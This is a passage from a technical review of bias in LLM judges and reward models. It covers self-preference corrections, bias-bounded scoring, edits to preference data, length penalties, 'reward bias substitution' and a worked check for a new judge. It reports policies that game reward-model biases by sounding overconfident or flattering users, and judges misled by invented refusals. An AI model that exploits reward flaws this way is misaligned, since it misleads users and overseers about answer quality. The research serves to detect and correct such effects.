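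The network learns, without human labels, to bring each judge's ratings closer to the average of all the judges' uncorrected ratings. On 100 new prompts with human annotations, the average correlation with human rankings rose from 0.65 to 0.81. Before the correction, judges rated their own answers between 21% below and 56% above the other judges' ratings. Afterwards, the range was 15% below to 4% above.

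The method also cut the disagreement between judges by up to 63%, but that figure is weaker evidence. Suppose three judges misrate a model by +40, +10 and −20 points, an average error of +10. Moving each judge halfway to the average gives errors of +25, +10 and −5, and the total size of the errors falls from 70 to 40. If all three judges like long answers and their errors are +50, +40 and +30, the same step gives +45, +40 and +35. The total stays at 120, although the judges now agree twice as closely. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their method might reinforce a bias that most judges share. The comparison with human rankings shows that it helped here.

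In *Mitigating Judgment Preference Bias in Large Language Models through Group-Based Polling*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) instead train the judges by having them poll one another. They report that the trained judges favor their own answers less and outperform judges trained on human-annotated verdicts. The training signal again comes from the group, so a bias the judges share would be hard to remove.

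### Limiting how far a bias can move a score

In *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation*, Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar (2026) change the judge's input in ways that should not matter, such as reformatting an answer, and measure how far the scores typically move. They then shrink all the scores towards a central value and add random noise. With their settings, this guarantees that another change of the same kind has at most a 1% chance of moving the set of scores by a distance of more than 0.5.

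Most of the correction comes from shrinking the scores, because the theorem sets a maximum for the noise but no minimum. To meet the 1% limit, scores must typically move by less than about 0.035. If a judge's scores typically move by 0.35, their spread would have to shrink to less than a tenth of the original.

On Arena-Hard, with four judges, the adjusted scores kept a correlation of 61% to 99% with the original rankings. A high correlation means the adjustment largely preserved the original ranking, including any bias in it. The guarantee also covers only the tested answers and changes that move the scores no more than the tested changes do.

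The method is unlikely to help much in training. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the scores, so shrinking them has no effect. The added noise averages out over thousands of answers, but the bias remains. The method is better suited to leaderboards, where it can stop readers from taking small differences seriously.

### Editing the preference data

Bharadwaj and colleagues correct the reward model by adding training pairs. They take pairs from human preference data in which neither answer has a certain feature, such as jargon. GPT-4o then rewrites the rejected answer to add the feature, and the new pair keeps the original winner. From these pairs, the reward model learns that jargon does not make an answer win.

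Suppose a dataset has 1,000 pairs in which only one answer contains a list, and the answer with the list is preferred in 655 of them, the rate that Bharadwaj and colleagues found in real data. Adding 310 pairs in which the answer with the list is rejected brings its share of wins down to 655 out of 1,310, or 50%. A 50% share is the right target only if people, all else equal, do not care about lists.

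The results fit this reasoning. After fine-tuning on the new pairs, the reward models' disagreement with the human majority fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length. But it rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. The original reward models had favoured structured answers about as often as people did, and sycophantic answers less often, so the new pairs overcorrected them. Over all five features, disagreement fell from 39.4% to 32.5%.

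Scores on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, barely changed. Bharadwaj and colleagues did not train a policy with the corrected reward models, so the experiment does not show whether a policy's behavior would change.

The same method might weaken a reward model's bonus for a word that appears in good answers without making them better, such as "AI" in the experiment by Hahm and colleagues. But it would not stop the word from spreading if the policy's better answers still contained it.

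### Taking length out of the reward

The most direct way to discourage long answers is to subtract a penalty from the reward for every token. According to Lamparth and colleagues, a variant of DPO called R-DPO would, under ideal training, produce the same policy as a fixed penalty on length. Other methods try to separate length from quality in the reward model. ODIN, for example, gives the reward model one output for length and another for content, and uses only the content score in training. Another method fits a curve to the relation between reward and length, then subtracts it from the reward.

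Lamparth and colleagues tested the curve method on five reward models. On AlpacaEval's prompts, the average size of the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037. These correlations pool answers to different prompts, so they don't directly measure the remaining length bias in best-of-N selection and GRPO, which compare answers to the same prompt.

Length and score can be uncorrelated across a set of answers even when longer answers to the same question score higher. Suppose an easy question has answers of 100 and 200 words that score 5 and 6, and a hard question has answers of 300 and 400 words that score 4.5 and 5.5. The longer answer to each question scores one point higher, but the correlation between length and score across all four answers is zero.

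After correction, the four strongest reward models gave higher scores to shorter answers among answers to the same AlpacaEval prompt. For three of them, the correlation between score and length was stronger than before the correction. On school mathematics, all five models gave higher scores to longer answers after correction. Using the corrected scores to choose the best of several solutions lowered accuracy by 3.6 points in one case.

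### A length penalty with a side effect

Lamparth and colleagues then used GRPO to train Llama 3.2 3B with a length penalty, using prompts from UltraFeedback and a Skywork reward model. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points for every 100 tokens, with four runs of 600 steps at each setting. The table compares the runs without a penalty to those with the 8-point penalty.

| Measure | No penalty | Largest penalty |
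|---|---|---|
| Average length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a right answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one | 72% | 65% |
| Correct answers to open factual questions (TriviaQA) | 56% | 41% |

The penalty shortened the answers, but the policy became more confident and less often right, and its confidence predicted correctness less well. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, so a developer who tested only those would have missed the decline. Training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused the change.

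When a correction for one bias redirects training towards another feature that the reward model also favours, Lamparth and colleagues call it *reward bias substitution*. Under a length penalty, for example, a policy that drops phrases such as "I'm not certain, but" gains reward both because its answers are shorter and because reward models tend to score answers without such phrases higher.

This explains the rise in confidence better than it explains the 15-point loss on TriviaQA. A small model may need extra words to recall a fact, so brevity itself may have caused part of the loss. Repeating the runs with an added penalty on unwarranted confidence would help separate the two effects.

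A length penalty might also encourage sycophancy. In 14,375 replies by eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, the replies that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others. However, sycophancy did not change significantly in the GRPO runs.

### Why tests on fixed answers cannot settle the matter

Lamparth and colleagues prove that tests on a fixed set of answers cannot show whether a bias is gone or has moved to another feature. The same reward model, correction and test answers can lead to either outcome, depending on the model that training starts from. Every score calculated from the test answers is the same in both cases, even if the tester knows each answer's true quality.

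A simplified version of the proof uses two features, length and confidence, that add nothing to quality. The reward model gives one point for each unit of length, confidence or quality, and the correction removes the points for length. In the test answers, length, confidence and quality are unrelated to one another. The corrected score no longer rises with length but still rises with quality, so the correction passes the test.

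The effect of training depends on which features occur together in the starting model's answers, because rewarding one feature also changes the features correlated with it. Suppose the starting model hedges more in its longer answers, so that length and confidence have a correlation of −0.5. With β = 1, the original reward raises confidence by one unit directly and lowers it by half a unit through the longer answers, a net rise of 0.5. Once the correction removes the length bonus, confidence rises by the full unit, even though the bonus for confidence is unchanged.

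Quality can change in the same way. If length and quality have a correlation of +0.5 across the starting model's answers, removing the length bonus lowers quality by half a unit. The table shows this correction's effect on four starting models, in standard deviations, assuming normally distributed features.

| The starting model's longer answers are | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
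|---|---|---|---|
| worse, and equally confident | 0 | +0.5 | The bias is gone |
| worse, and less confident | +0.5 | +0.5 | Better answers, but the bias has moved |
| better, and less confident | +0.5 | −0.5 | The bias has moved and the answers are worse |
| better, and equally confident | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

Adding more test answers or features to the test does not help, because the missing information is about the starting model. However, the proof assumes that the test answers come from a source other than the starting model. If they come from the starting model, a tester who knows β can in principle predict the result of training by giving more weight to answers with higher rewards. The prediction becomes unreliable when training favours answers that the starting model rarely writes.

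Real reward models show a similar gap between test scores and training results. Lamparth and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which the reward model with the best RewardBench score produced the weakest policy.

### What 30 published methods reported

The remedy is to measure the trained policy's answers. Lamparth and colleagues prove that we can distinguish the outcomes in the table by comparing a policy trained with the original reward to one trained with the corrected reward. The comparison requires measuring the changes in true quality and in every other feature that might absorb the optimization pressure. They recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy.

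A survey of 30 published works on correcting biases in preference learning found none that reported how a correction affected answer quality, a stated list of other features, and the policy's confidence. In five, quality fell in at least one setting. One of the five, a method from the survey's own group, still improved results for four of five reward models. Twelve others reported better answers from the policy or from best-of-N selection, but not what happened to a stated list of other features. The remaining 13 did not measure the change in quality of the policy's or best-of-N answers. None of the 30 measured the policy's confidence.

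Some of the methods may well have removed the bias they targeted, but the published evidence doesn't show which ones did and which shifted it to other features. The remedy can only rule out a shift to features that someone has thought to measure.

Li, Lou and colleagues used a scaled reward to shorten Qwen3's answers. Their correction belongs in this uncertain group because length and benchmark scores would not show a change in how confident the answers sounded.

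### A worked check for a new judge

Suppose a developer learns that its judge favours lists and wants to replace it with a judge that seems neutral. The numbers below are invented, but the steps mostly follow what Lamparth and colleagues recommend.

Before training, the developer samples answers to 500 prompts from the current policy and makes two matched versions for each prompt, one with a list and one without. Both judges compare every pair in both orders. Human raters compare the same pairs, because the judges should prefer lists as often as humans do, which may not be 50% of the time. With 500 pairs, chance rarely moves a neutral judge's rate more than 4.4 points from 50%, so a 60/40 preference would stand out. The developer repeats the test for length, confident wording and agreement with the user.

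Next, each judge picks the best of 16 answers to every prompt. This previews the effects of training with much less compute. If the new judge's picks contain fewer lists but sound more certain, the developer has found a problem without doing a training run.

The developer also compares the spread of the two judges' scores. When training uses a KL penalty, a narrower spread has the same effect as a stronger penalty (a larger β), so lists could become rarer even if the new judge valued them just as much relative to quality. Rescaling the new judge's scores to the old spread removes this effect. GRPO largely does this already, because it divides by the standard deviation.

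The developer does two short training runs from the same starting model, one with the old judge and one with the new, and repeats both with several random seeds. Comparing the new policy only with the starting model would not separate the effect of the new judge from the effects of training in general. A second pair of runs from another model family is worthwhile because the same correction can work with one starting model and fail with another.

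**After training.** The final evaluation should not depend on either judge. Evaluators should use programs or answer keys to check responses to questions with definite answers, and have human raters compare the two policies' answers blind. A third judge can cover more prompts. It should come from another developer, and should not have labelled the training data, written the rubric or produced text that the policy learned from. It should also have different instructions, because a judge given the same rubric may reward the same tricks.

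| Measure | Old judge's policy | New judge's policy |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with lists | 70% | 35% |
| Average length | 310 tokens | 240 tokens |
| Average stated confidence | 78% | 86% |
| Correct on 2,000 questions with known answers | 64% | 59% |
| Preferred by the third judge | 46% | 54% |
| Preferred by human raters (400 pairs) | 57% | 43% |

The new judge has halved the use of lists, and the third judge prefers the new policy. But accuracy has fallen by more than chance would explain, answers have become more confident, and people prefer the old policy. The third judge probably favors confident answers too. Someone should also read a sample of answers from each policy, because no table would have shown the invented refusals that misled both gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1.

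To find out what went wrong, the developer can train again on weighted averages of the two judges' scores, trying several weights. If some mixture gives better answers than the old judge alone, the full change was too strong. If every mixture makes the answers worse, the old judge's preference for lists was probably also rewarding something useful, such as complete explanations. The developer could instead keep the new judge and add a penalty for unwarranted confidence, but this further correction needs the same pair of runs and measurements.
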